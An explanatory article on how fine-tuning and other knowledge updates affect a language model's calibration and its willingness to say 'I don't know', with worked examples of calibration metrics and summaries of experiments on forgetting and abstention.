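# How accurate a language model's self-knowledge stays after its knowledge is updated

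## Self-knowledge in language models and how an update can upset it

A large language model is a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. In the process, it learns facts that it can use to answer questions. Its self-knowledge is its ability to tell which questions it can answer correctly. A model with good self-knowledge gives high confidence to its right answers and low confidence to its wrong ones, or declines to answer when it would have been wrong.

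Software that runs on these models depends on this ability. A customer-support tool can pass doubtful answers to a person, and a research agent can search the web before giving a figure, but only if some signal marks the doubtful cases. That signal is specific to one version of the model, and developers keep changing models after release. An update is any change to a deployed model's weights (the numbers in which the network stores what it has learned) that alters its knowledge. It changes which questions the model can answer, but ordinary training on new facts has no step that adjusts the model's confidence to match.

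*A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a model's self-knowledge from its self-expression, the ability to express what it knows in its answers. The distinction matters for updates because a change in a model's answers can look exactly like a change in its knowledge.

Measuring a model's self-knowledge requires a separate test of what the model knows. In *BEHONEST*, Chern, Hu and colleagues (2024) count a question as known if the model answers it correctly when they sample its answer several times. Some older benchmarks use one fixed list of answerable and unanswerable questions for every model. A fixed list is unsuitable for studying updates, because an updated model may know answers that the previous version didn't.

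### Ways of measuring confidence

Confidence is a number for how likely an answer is to be right. The cheapest source is token probability. A model writes an answer one token at a time and assigns each token a probability given everything before it, so the probability of an answer Y to a question X is a product:

P(Y | X) = P(y₁ | X) × P(y₂ | X, y₁) × P(y₃ | X, y₁, y₂) × …

This takes no extra computation, but the model's provider has to expose the probabilities. Longer answers also score lower simply because more terms are multiplied together, and an answer's wording affects its score too much. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020) includes a question for which the correct answer "devoted" had a probability of 0.04 and the paraphrase "dedicated" had 0.94.

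Another way to measure a model's confidence is to ask the same question repeatedly, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and see how well the answers agree. If eight samples out of ten name the same city, the confidence is 0.8. Anyone with access to the model can do this, but they have to run it ten times. Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, point out that a model that keeps repeating the same wrong answer gets a perfect score. A variant of this method changes the wording of the question. Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, phrased each fact in five ways and averaged the model's confidence in the chosen answer across them. For one version of Google's small Gemma 3 model, this cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.267 to 0.053.

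A model can also grade its own answer. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) showed a model a question and the answer it had just produced, asked whether the answer was true or false, and measured the probability it assigned to "true", which they called P(True). A weakness of this method is that models are biased toward their own answers. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), some wrong answers received a confidence near zero when they came from the user but up to 60% when they came from the model itself.

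The simplest measure is stated confidence, where the prompt asks for a percentage and the model writes one. These percentages tend to be too high. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models, which stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. The gap is wider on unfamiliar material. For example, on the culturally specific questions of *MSQA* (2026), most models were only 20 to 50% accurate even where they reported more than 90% confidence. Stated confidence also differs from the other measures. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found it to be 25 to 60 percentage points higher than token probability on the same questions, so a claim that a model's confidence fell after an update means little unless it specifies the measure.

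Finally, abstention is a yes-or-no signal, in which the model either answers or says that it doesn't know. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) ask 6,000 difficult factual questions and instruct each model to answer only if it is confident. They compute the share of all responses that were not correct that were wrong answers, rather than partial answers or refusals. As of October 2026, the lowest figure on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* was 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon. Abstention depends on both self-knowledge and policy, meaning how much doubt it takes before the model declines. But it draws on the same signals as the numerical measures. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), token-based confidence and stated confidence each helped predict when a model would abstain, even after the researchers controlled for the other.

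### Scoring confidence against accuracy

A model is well calibrated if its confidence agrees with its accuracy: of the answers at 80% confidence, 80% are right. The usual measure of how far a model departs from this is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

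ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy of group − mean confidence of group|

Because ECE uses absolute values, it doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. Michael and colleagues therefore also report a signed error, mean confidence minus accuracy over all answers, which is positive when the model is overconfident.

The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which neither number does. A model that is right 65% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.65 has an ECE of zero, but its confidence is useless for picking out its mistakes. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is guessing.

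Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It answers 60 with confidence 0.9 and gets 45 of them right. It answers the other 40 with confidence 0.5 and gets 20 right. An update then teaches the model some of what it was missing, so it now gets 32 of those 40 right, but its confidence on every question stays the same.

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Right among the 60 answers at 0.9 | 45 (75%) | 45 (75%) |
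| Right among the 40 answers at 0.5 | 20 (50%) | 32 (80%) |
| Accuracy | 65% | 77% |
| Mean confidence | 74% | 74% |
| ECE | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Signed error | +0.09 | −0.03 |
| AUC | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Before the update, only the first group is off, by 0.15, and it holds 60% of the answers, so ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09. After the update, the second group is off by 0.30 in the other direction, which adds 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.12 and raises ECE to 0.21. The model has become more accurate but worse calibrated. Someone who looked only at the signed error would conclude that calibration had improved, because +0.09 and −0.12 nearly cancel. The AUC has also fallen below 0.5, because answers given with 0.5 confidence are now right more often than those given with 0.9.

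One remedy is to report the overconfident and underconfident parts of calibration error separately, as *V-ECE* (2026) does. The two parts add up to the total error, and in the example they are 0.09 and 0.12.

Errors can also cancel inside ECE when questions on which a model is overconfident fall in the same confidence group as questions on which it is underconfident. Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, found this with Laya, a small model that picks an answer from a list of options. Its ECE over 1,065 synthetic questions was fairly low, at 0.073, but it was overconfident by 0.22 on questions with eleven or more options and underconfident by 0.05 on those with three to five. Computing ECE separately for each kind of question and averaging the results gave 0.143. An update that adds knowledge in one subject and destroys it in another could produce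 a misleadingly low ECE in the same way.

ECE also tends to be too high on small samples. In Khan and Misri's simulations, even a perfectly calibrated model could reach 0.20 by chance on 25 questions, compared with about 0.05 on 681. Researchers divide answers into confidence groups differently, some using equal confidence ranges and others equal numbers of answers, so values from different papers are only roughly comparable.

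### The early evidence that models know what they know

In 2020, Jiang and colleagues found that the answer probabilities of T5, BART and GPT-2, then among the strongest public models, were badly calibrated. Two years later, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested models of up to 52 billion parameters and found that the larger ones were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, provided that the prompt listed the options with letters. P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being correct, stayed near 50% when the prompt contained no worked examples, but became reasonably calibrated with twenty examples.

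They also trained the model to predict, from the question alone, how often it would answer correctly. For each trivia question they sampled 30 answers and trained an extra output on the model to predict the share that were correct. They called this prediction P(IK), for "I know". On new trivia questions it reached an AUC of 0.864. It transferred only partly to other tasks. On LAMBADA, a test in which a model completes a passage of a story, the AUC was 0.606 and the predicted probabilities were uniformly too low. Adding LAMBADA and two other tasks to the training raised the AUC on LAMBADA to 0.853.

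These results could also arise if P(IK) measured how hard a question is for language models in general and had little to do with what the particular model knows. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of equal size trained on different text, using only questions that one model got right and the other got wrong (650 in one direction and 826 in the other). Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions that only A answered correctly and 0.408 on those that only B did. Model B's average was 0.477 on its own questions and 0.409 on A's. Each model's average was higher on the questions it could answer, but only by about 0.06.

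That number is worrying for updates because an update doesn't change a question's general difficulty. An estimator that mostly tracks difficulty will give the question nearly the same score before and after the update, whatever the model has learned or lost.

### Ways of changing what a model knows

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions and answers about a company's products. Developers use it to add facts and to change behavior, and one run often does both.

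Knowledge editing changes a single chosen fact, such as who heads a government, usually through a small computed change to the weights. It is meant to leave everything else in the model unchanged.

Continued pretraining resumes the original next-token training on new text, such as a year of news or a body of medical papers. It can change a lot of knowledge at once, and nobody has an exact list of the facts that went in.

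Supplying documents at answer time puts the relevant text in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged, so it isn't strictly an update. It is a useful comparison because the model's confidence seems to adjust to the added information. When Kadavath and colleagues asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when they put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, although the estimator had never trained on questions with articles attached. This result doesn't show whether confidence responds as well to a fact learned through a change to the weights.

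Papers use the word "hallucination" for two kinds of wrong answer after an update. A fact is lost when the model answered a question correctly before the update and answers it wrongly afterward. A guess is an answer the model gives without knowing the correct one. Counting lost facts requires comparing two versions of a model, but guesses can be counted in one. The AA-Omniscience hallucination rate measures guesses, while papers on fine-tuning often use "hallucination" for lost facts. A wrong answer can be both a lost fact and a guess. Teaching the model to abstain can stop the guessing, but it does not restore the fact.

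### Four ways an update can upset self-knowledge

An update can increase a model's knowledge without raising its confidence to match. In the table's example, the model answers 12 more questions correctly, but its confidence in each of those answers is still 0.5. The harm is mostly waste, because the model declines questions it could now answer or searches for answers unnecessarily.

The harm is worse when an update removes knowledge but leaves confidence unchanged. In the same set of 100 answers, suppose an update erases 15 of the 45 facts that the model had answered correctly at 0.9 confidence. The user then receives 15 new wrong answers, all at the model's highest confidence. Accuracy falls from 65% to 50%, mean confidence remains at 74%, and ECE and the signed error both rise to 0.24. The AUC drops to exactly 0.5.

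An update can also leave knowledge as it was and change only the report. If the training examples never include an "I don't know", the model may stop abstaining without having forgotten anything. How much abstention alone can matter is visible in a pair of models from *KGHaluBench* (2026). Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both gave descriptions that matched the reference for 38.8% of the test's subjects, so by that measure they knew equally much. Llama abstained more, and its hallucination rate was 30% against Gemma's 59%. (The match in knowledge is approximate, since a model that declines often may be holding back some right answers.)

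Numerical confidence can shift in the same way. Kadavath and colleagues looked briefly at models after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model toward responses that people rate highly, and the probabilities appeared very badly calibrated. They then raised the temperature, a constant that divides the model's raw scores, to 2.5. This flattened the probabilities and largely repaired the calibration on three different tests. Since a single constant could do that, the training had probably distorted the scale of the probabilities much more than the information in them. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) still finds significant miscalibration, particularly in models trained with reinforcement learning. On trivia questions, the small open model Qwen3 4B ranked its answers well by confidence (AUC 0.829), but its confidence was poorly calibrated (ECE 0.255).

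The remaining failure lies outside the model, in thresholds and estimators built from data about an earlier version of it. Many applications compare confidence with a fixed threshold, sometimes a conformal one, which a developer computes from past answers to cap the error rate. Others use a separate estimator, such as a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property like "this question is answerable" from the model's internal activations. After the update in the table, a rule that releases answers with confidence above 0.8 would release 60 answers, of which 75% are right, and withhold 40, of which 80% are right. Systems like these would need confidence that follows the model's knowledge as it changes, without new labeled answers each time. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (Wang, Hofweber and colleagues, 2026) calls this "persistent calibration".

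Sometimes the part outside the model is missing after an update. The released version of Laya includes a table of temperatures that correct its confidence, one for each kind of question. Khan and Misri examined 30 retrained versions, and none had the table.

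## Fine-tuning on new facts and the loss of old ones

Question-and-answer pairs for fine-tuning usually include some facts the model doesn't know. Many researchers suspected that training on these facts makes a model less truthful in general, because it learns to produce answers its own knowledge doesn't support. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using Google's PaLM 2 and short factual questions.

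To find out which facts were new to the model, they asked it every question with ten different prompts, each containing four worked examples. They recorded the model's most likely answer to each prompt and also sampled further answers with some randomness. The results put every question into one of four levels, in a scheme called SliCK:

| Level | What the model did before fine-tuning |
|---|---|
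| HighlyKnown | Its most likely answer was right with every prompt |
| MaybeKnown | Its most likely answer was right with some prompts |
| WeaklyKnown | Its most likely answer was never right, but a sampled answer sometimes was |
| Unknown | It never gave the right answer |

SliCK resembles the repeated-sampling measure of confidence, except that it counts how often the model gives the correct answer, so it needs an answer key. In effect, it measures the model's confidence in the true answer.

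PaLM 2 learned the Unknown examples much more slowly than the ones that matched its knowledge. If training stopped early, the model had picked up few of the new facts and still did well on other questions. If training went on until the model had learned nearly everything in the training set, its accuracy on other questions fell. Across many runs, a linear formula described test accuracy in percentage points:

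accuracy = constant + 7.3 × (known examples learned ÷ size of training set) − 8.3 × (Unknown examples learned ÷ size of training set)

The formula accounted for 86% of the variation. It puts a model that has fully learned a training set of new facts 15.6 points below one that has fully learned a set of familiar facts. Early stopping is an easy protection, but it works by keeping the model from learning the new facts, which are often the reason for the update.

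### The fall on held-out facts

Fine-tuning might cause such errors by teaching a model to answer even when it doesn't know the answer, or by damaging what it already knows. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed to isolate the second effect.

The experiments mainly used Qwen 2.5-1.5B, a small open model, and four kinds of fact, such as which country a place is in. The training set combined 8,000 HighlyKnown facts with 8,000 Unknown ones. The HighlyKnown facts teach the model the question format without teaching it anything new, and accuracy on the Unknown facts shows how much it has learned. A third set, containing other HighlyKnown facts of the same four kinds, was kept out of training and used to count lost facts.

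Accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93% after one or two passes through the data, while the model was learning the format. It then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model began to absorb the Unknown facts. When the researchers left the Unknown facts out of the training set, held-out accuracy stayed at about 96%, so the loss came from learning new facts. Two larger models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, showed the same pattern, with held-out accuracy ending at 85 to 86% with new facts and at 95 to 97% without them.

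The researchers then froze parts of the network during training. This type of model alternates attention layers, which move information between tokens, with feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and seem to store many factual associations.

| Weights trained | Unknown facts learned | Known training facts right | Held-out facts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
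| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| All, without Unknown facts | – | 99.9% | 95.8% |

Training only the attention layers preserved the old facts because the model learned almost none of the new ones. When the researchers trained two of the three weight matrices in each feed-forward layer, the model learned 24% of the new facts and got 88% of the held-out ones right. Freezing is therefore useful when a developer wants to change only a model's format or style. It may be harder in larger models. Kaplan and colleagues write in their appendix on larger models that training the whole attention block still caused forgetting, and that they had to train only one of its matrices.

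### Self-distillation

To let a model learn new facts without losing old ones, Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation, which penalizes the model for drifting away from an earlier copy of itself. They first trained for one pass on the known facts, so that the model learned the format, and froze a copy as the "teacher". Then they continued training the model itself, the "student", on the full set with this loss:

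L = L_task + λ × L_distill

L_distill = τ² × mean over tokens of KL( softmax(z_teacher ÷ τ) ‖ softmax(z_student ÷ τ) )

L_task is the ordinary next-token prediction loss. The z's are the raw scores each copy assigns to every possible next token, and softmax turns them into probabilities. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's and is zero when they match. The temperature τ sets how strongly the comparison concentrates on the most likely tokens, and λ is the weight of the penalty. The researchers used λ = 1 and τ = 0.5.

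With this loss, held-out accuracy ended at 90.8%, about 2 points below its peak, and the model still learned 93.4% of the new facts. Methods that restrain the weights protected much less knowledge for the same amount of learning. The best of them was low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small addition to frozen weights, and its held-out accuracy ended at 83.4%. With a penalty for moving the weights away from a saved copy, accuracy ended at 80.9%.

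Most of the penalty's effect comes from the most probable tokens. In a related test, the model lost about 3 points when Kaplan and colleagues compared student and teacher on only the teacher's 76 most probable tokens. It lost about 10 when they chose 76 tokens at random, the same as with no distillation.

Another experiment tested the method on Alpaca, a set of general instructions with model-written responses, in which facts appear only incidentally. Ordinary fine-tuning on 15,000 of these examples left accuracy on known facts 7.4 points below its peak, compared with 1.7 points for self-distillation and 0.9 for attention-only training. These differences are less certain because the test had only 229 questions. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy by only 2.6 points relative to the original model.

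The researchers measured accuracy but not calibration, though their loss function should also affect confidence. The task term pulls the probability of a newly taught answer toward 1, while the distillation term pulls it toward the teacher's value, which is close to 0 for an Unknown fact. With λ = 1 and τ = 1, the two terms balance at about 0.5. At τ = 0.5, they balance between 0.5 and 0.63, depending on how the teacher spreads its probability over other answers. The model can still give the right answer if no other token scores higher, but its token probability will be low for an answer it has learned. If real training comes close to this balance, self-distillation preserves old facts but leaves the model underconfident about new ones. This problem is separate from the harm that some distillation does to stated confidence.

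### Why similar names interfere

Kaplan and colleagues considered three explanations for the lost facts. If fine-tuning teaches the model to guess, any set of unknown facts should cause a similar loss. If the model is running out of capacity, the loss should grow with the number of new facts, whatever they are about. If new facts interfere with old ones that the network represents in a similar way, the loss should depend on the names in the new facts.

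The researchers invented places and assigned each one to a real country. Some had names made from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The question and the training procedure were the same for both. With a million new facts, held-out accuracy fell by 39 points for the city-like names and by at most 4 for the random identifiers. The model learned all the new facts in both cases, so neither guessing nor limited capacity explains the difference.

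The researchers then made intermediate kinds of names by replacing one or two pieces of a city-like name with pieces of a random identifier. Before training the model on 10,000 facts for each kind of name, they used cosine similarity to measure how closely its internal representation of each kind resembled those of real cities. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

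| Invented name | Similarity to real cities | Held-out accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| City-like, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| City-like, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Fully city-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The internal representations of the held-out places also shifted more when the new names resembled city names. In a middle layer, the shift was about 11% for city-like names and about 5% for random identifiers. With self-distillation, the shift for city-like names was also about 5%.

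A simplified model of memory explains the pattern. Each subject, such as Milan, has a key, which is the vector k that represents it inside the network. Each answer, such as Italy, has an output vector u. The memory is a matrix W that adds up one product for every stored fact:

W = Σ u_answer k_subjectᵀ

The score of an answer y for a subject x is

s_y(x) = u_yᵀ W k_x

and the model gives the answer with the highest score. Training on a new fact, such as "Bergadena is in Greece", adds another product to the same matrix. This changes the score of answer y for Milan by

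η × ⟨u_y, u_Greece − ū⟩ × ⟨k_Bergadena, k_Milan⟩

where η is the learning rate, ū is the average output vector under the model's current prediction, and the angle brackets are inner products. The last factor is the overlap between the two keys. Because Bergadena and Milan have similar keys, the training that ties Bergadena to Greece also raises the score of Greece for Milan. A random identifier gives the memory an equally strong push, but little of it reaches Milan.

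Over many new facts, these pushes accumulate. Let S be the sum of the squared overlaps between Milan's key and the keys of all the new subjects, and d the number of dimensions of the vectors. Let m be the margin, which is the score of Italy for Milan before training minus the score of its strongest competitor. The probability of losing the fact is then roughly

P(lost) ≈ g( m ÷ (η √(S ÷ d)) )

where g is a decreasing function. More new facts, greater overlap and a higher learning rate all raise the risk, and a larger margin lowers it.

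Kaplan and colleagues use the formula only to predict which facts are at greater risk. Its derivation assumes that the keys stay fixed during training, but the representations shifted. It also assumes that every new fact has a different answer, but many of the invented places share a country. The measured similarities can't be used directly as overlaps either. A million identifiers with an overlap of 0.45 would give a far larger S than 10,000 city-like names with an overlap of 0.71, yet the identifiers did less damage. The identifiers' overlap would have to be below about 0.07 for the formula to fit. One possible reason for the mismatch is that all the representations in a network share a large component, which raises every cosine similarity without causing interference.

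### Confidence before an update as a warning

The margin largely determines the model's confidence, which links this account to self-knowledge. If only two answers are plausible, a margin of 2.2 gives the likelier one a probability of 0.9, and a margin of 0.4 gives it 0.6. If two facts have the same overlap, the model should be more likely to lose the one it was less confident about. A developer could then use the model's confidence before an update to choose which answers to recheck afterward.

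The evidence partly supports this. In Qwen 2.5-1.5B, Kaplan and colleagues found that accuracy on held-out MaybeKnown facts fell by about 21 points, from 64% to 43%, compared with 13 points for HighlyKnown facts. In the two larger models, it fell by 18 to 19 points for MaybeKnown facts and 11 to 12 for HighlyKnown ones. New facts caused only part of the drop, since accuracy on MaybeKnown facts fell to about 60% even when the training set contained only known facts. Compared with training on known facts alone, training on new facts led to about 28% fewer right answers on MaybeKnown questions and 16% fewer on HighlyKnown ones.

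Accuracy on WeaklyKnown facts, however, was higher after training with new facts (about 14%) than after training without them (4 to 5%). The formula doesn't cover these facts because another answer already outscored the right one before training, so there was no positive margin to lose.

The older results are mixed too. Gekhman and colleagues compared PaLM 2's accuracy at the early-stopping point with its accuracy after full training. When the training set contained the four levels in their natural proportions, accuracy fell from 98.0% to 95.5% on HighlyKnown questions and from 67.6% to 61.7% on MaybeKnown ones, as the margin would predict. When every training example was Unknown, it fell from 95.6% to 55.8% on HighlyKnown questions and from 52.9% to 36.6% on MaybeKnown ones. The model lost 42% of its right answers on the questions it knew best and 31% on those it knew less well, so high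 confidence before the update gave no protection in this case.

### When a whole kind of fact is new

Training sets made up entirely of new facts seem to do a distinct kind of damage. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this with 3,000 invented people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a field of study. They used continued pretraining to teach Qwen 2.5-1.5B the facts for 2,000 of them, half of whom were used for fine-tuning and half for testing. The other 1,000 people stayed unknown to the model.

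Accuracy on the test people's birth years was 55% when all the fine-tuning questions about birth years involved known people, and 25% when they all involved unknown people. Accuracy on death years barely changed, from 65% to 62%. When the experiment was repeated with real facts, accuracy fell by 37% of its original value on the kind of fact that was new in training, by 3% on the other kinds in the training set, and by 7% on a broader set of questions drawn from Wikidata.

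How fast accuracy declined depended on the mix of new and known facts within each kind. Accuracy declined slowly when the researchers replaced a small share of the known birth years with new ones, but much faster when they used the same number of new birth years and removed the known ones, even though the training set was still mostly familiar facts. A developer who adds a small batch of facts of an entirely new kind may therefore do more harm than the size of the batch suggests.

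Dang and colleagues trace the damage to attention. After training on new facts, the model gave less attention to the person's name when it produced an answer, and accuracy declined along with attention. A penalty that kept the outputs of the attention layers close to their earlier values reduced the decline in accuracy. So did a method called KnownPatch, which puts some known facts at the end of training. When these made up 20% of the data, accuracy was close to that of a model trained entirely on known facts, and better than when the researchers shuffled the same examples together. If a model gives less attention to the name, it could get both firmly and weakly known facts wrong, which would fit the PaLM 2 results with all-Unknown training.

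This explanation has to be consistent with the freezing experiment, in which nearly all the loss occurred while the attention weights stayed fixed. Attention can still shift in that case, because the attention layers receive altered input from the feed-forward layers. But the loss can't require changes to the attention weights themselves.

The damage also depended more on the wording of questions than on their meaning. For a training question about whether someone's birth year is odd, Dang and colleagues tested a nearly identical question about whether it is even, and a long paraphrase of the original. Across twelve such tasks, accuracy fell by an average of 17% on similarly worded questions with a different meaning and 7% on paraphrases. A check after an update is therefore more likely to find lost facts if its questions are worded like the training questions.

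### Whether a lost fact is gone

A model that gives a wrong answer may still have the fact stored in its weights. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that some of the losses they measured may be failures of recall. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of facts that a model could no longer use.

In one experiment, Qwen3-4B was fine-tuned on twenty invented facts one after another, with each update applied on top of the previous ones. One fact was about a metal called Zorvathine that melts when it gets cold. One version of the experiment repeated the same statement of each fact, while another used 24 varied examples, such as paraphrases, questions and consequences. After the twentieth fact, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about the earlier facts in the first version and 46% in the second.

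In a separate experiment, the researchers taught the model one fact and then ten more. Using varied examples to teach the ten later facts raised accuracy on the first by about 38 points, but how they had taught the first fact had no clear effect.

To look for traces of forgotten facts, the researchers tracked the log-probability that the model assigned to a standard statement of each fact. This rose when the model learned the fact and declined as it learned others. Among the facts taught by repetition, the model failed every question about a fact at the end in 54 cases. In the median case, 69% of the original rise in log-probability remained. Of the wrong answers, 69% contained material from a fact learned later. The newer facts often seemed to interfere with the older ones without erasing them.

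The evidence is indirect, because O'Neill and colleagues didn't show that anyone could recover the lost answers, for instance by reading them from the model's activations. Some of the remaining log-probability may reflect familiarity with the style of the statements. Even with varied examples, the updates also lowered accuracy on 100 unrelated tasks from 81% to 62%.

If such traces are real, measures of confidence could give conflicting results after an update. A measure that scores a given statement might still give the old fact a higher score, while the model's written answer and its token probability reflect the new one.

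### New facts that leak into unrelated answers

Training a model on a new fact can also change its answers to questions it could already answer. For *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,320 short texts, many of them absurd, and trained models on each one separately. One text stated that people associate joy with the color vermilion. After training on it, the model also gave "vermilion" as the color of sand, polluted water and human skin, where it had previously given other answers with high certainty.

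The researchers measured the leakage with a priming score, which compares the probability of the new word before and after training in prompts that have nothing to do with the text:

priming score = mean over prompts of P_after(word) ÷ P_before(word)

The score is a ratio, so it can be high even if the word remains unlikely. But Sun and colleagues confirmed that models produced the word more often as its probability rose. The leakage mostly stayed within a theme, so a text about a color had much less effect on prompts about countries or jobs. The leakage was less predictable when models read the text in the prompt without being trained on it.

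The best predictor of leakage was the probability the model gave the new word in its own text before training. Leakage usually followed when that probability was below about 0.001, and there was very little above that. This relationship held in PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama, and in one experiment it appeared after the model had trained on the text only three times. The cause is still unclear. Leakage grew as the model memorized the text in PaLM 2, but not in Gemma or Llama.

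The pattern suggests making the text less surprising as a precaution. For the texts that had the highest priming scores, the researchers wrote longer versions that introduced intermediate ideas before the surprising word. This cut the score by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in Gemma and Llama. Discarding the largest 8% of the weight changes cut the score by a median of 96% in PaLM 2, and the model still retained the text.

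A developer can therefore check token probabilities for two warning signs before an update. Low confidence in an old fact suggests the model will lose it more easily, and a low probability for a new fact suggests it is more likely to leak.

### Does confidence fall when a fact is lost?

None of these studies measured whether a model's confidence in its answer falls when it loses a fact. Under the interference account, it could fall or stay high. At the point where Greece overtakes Italy as the answer for Milan, the two have equal scores, so neither can have a probability above 0.5. A confidence threshold would therefore catch many facts that the model had only just lost. But if training pushes Greece far ahead of Italy, the model will give the wrong answer with high confidence. Kaplan and colleagues could have distinguished the two cases by recording the token probabilities of the answers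 to their held-out questions before and after training, but they reported only accuracy.

The closest measurement concerns facts that a model never learned. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on invented biographies. If a model knows nothing about a person, its best prediction of, say, their university is to give each university a probability proportional to how common it is. The models learned to do this early. But as soon as they began to learn facts about individuals, they also became overconfident about people who were not in the training data.

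When the researchers then fine-tuned the models on new people, the stored facts about the earlier ones quickly deteriorated. If a model handles questions about these lost facts the way it handles questions about people who weren't in its training data, its wrong answers will be overconfident too. The traces that O'Neill and colleagues found might reduce this overconfidence, because a partly retained answer could compete with the wrong one.

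## Fine-tuned models that stop saying "I don't know"

In a typical fine-tuning set, every question has a definite answer, and the people who write the answers can't tell which ones the model already knows. A model trained on such data may learn to guess. Kaplan and colleagues showed that this doesn't explain why models lost facts in their experiments, but it could explain why a model stops saying "I don't know" after an update and guesses at answers it never knew.

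John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a talk in April 2023 that such data teach a model to guess. According to the technology news site The Decoder, he described a model's knowledge as a graph of facts, and fine-tuning as learning a function that reads answers out of it. If the model already knows that Star Wars is science fiction, training it to give that answer teaches it to state what it knows. But if it is trained to answer "Solo" when asked for the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo, and that title isn't in its graph, it learns to answer without knowing. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, adds that a model trained on another model's answers may also learn to decline questions it could answer, because the other model couldn't answer them.

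Schulman's remedy was reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and receives a score for each. Goldberg suggests a high score for a right answer, a fairly low one for abstaining and a strong penalty for a wrong answer. The model may first need some supervised examples of "I don't know", since a model that never abstains can't be rewarded for doing so.

Readers of Goldberg's post objected that fine-tuning all of a model's weights also changes the graph, so the Han Solo example might teach the model the title. The slow learning that Gekhman and colleagues observed in PaLM 2 partly answers this, because for much of a training run the model is being trained on answers it hasn't yet learned. Another reader pointed to OpenAI's results for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, in which supervised fine-tuning reduced hallucination and adding reinforcement learning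 increased it.

### A default answer for unfamiliar questions

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, turned the argument into a prediction they could test. They call a training example unfamiliar if the model does badly on its question before fine-tuning. Such answers are hard to learn one by one, but the model can still reduce its loss by learning what the answers to unfamiliar questions look like in general. The best "blind guess" of this kind is

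P_unf = the distribution P that minimizes Σ loss(P, sᵢ)

where the sum runs over the unfamiliar training examples and sᵢ is the training answer, or the reward function, for example i. P_unf is the same for every question. Kang and colleagues predicted that a fine-tuned model would fall back on it whenever a new question was unfamiliar.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned two copies of Llama 2 7B on MMLU, a set of exam questions with options A to D. For one copy, the training answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over the four letters. For the other, half were B and half were C. Both models favored the correct answer on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached an even spread and the second's approached 50% B and 50% C.

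The researchers then trained three models on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The first was trained only on true answers, and it gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar. The second was trained to answer "I don't know" to every unfamiliar question, and it abstained more often as questions became less familiar. The third was trained on the same number of "I don't know" answers, but assigned without regard to familiarity, and it abstained equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions. Adding examples of abstention to a training set therefore helps only if they are attached to questions unfamiliar to the model being trained.

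Zhang, Diao and Lin (2023), in *R-Tuning*, had already based a training method on this kind of matching. They compare the training set with what the model knows and teach the model to decline or express doubt on questions outside that knowledge. The trained models also declined more appropriately on tasks that were not in the training data.

Reinforcement learning also produces a default, which depends on the reward. Kang and colleagues gave +2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. When abstaining also scored −3, the model learned to guess on unfamiliar questions, and when abstaining scored 0, it learned to abstain. Guessing at random among four options scores an average of 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75, which is better than −3 but worse than 0. The second reward works like a confidence threshold, because answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being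 right is above 60%.

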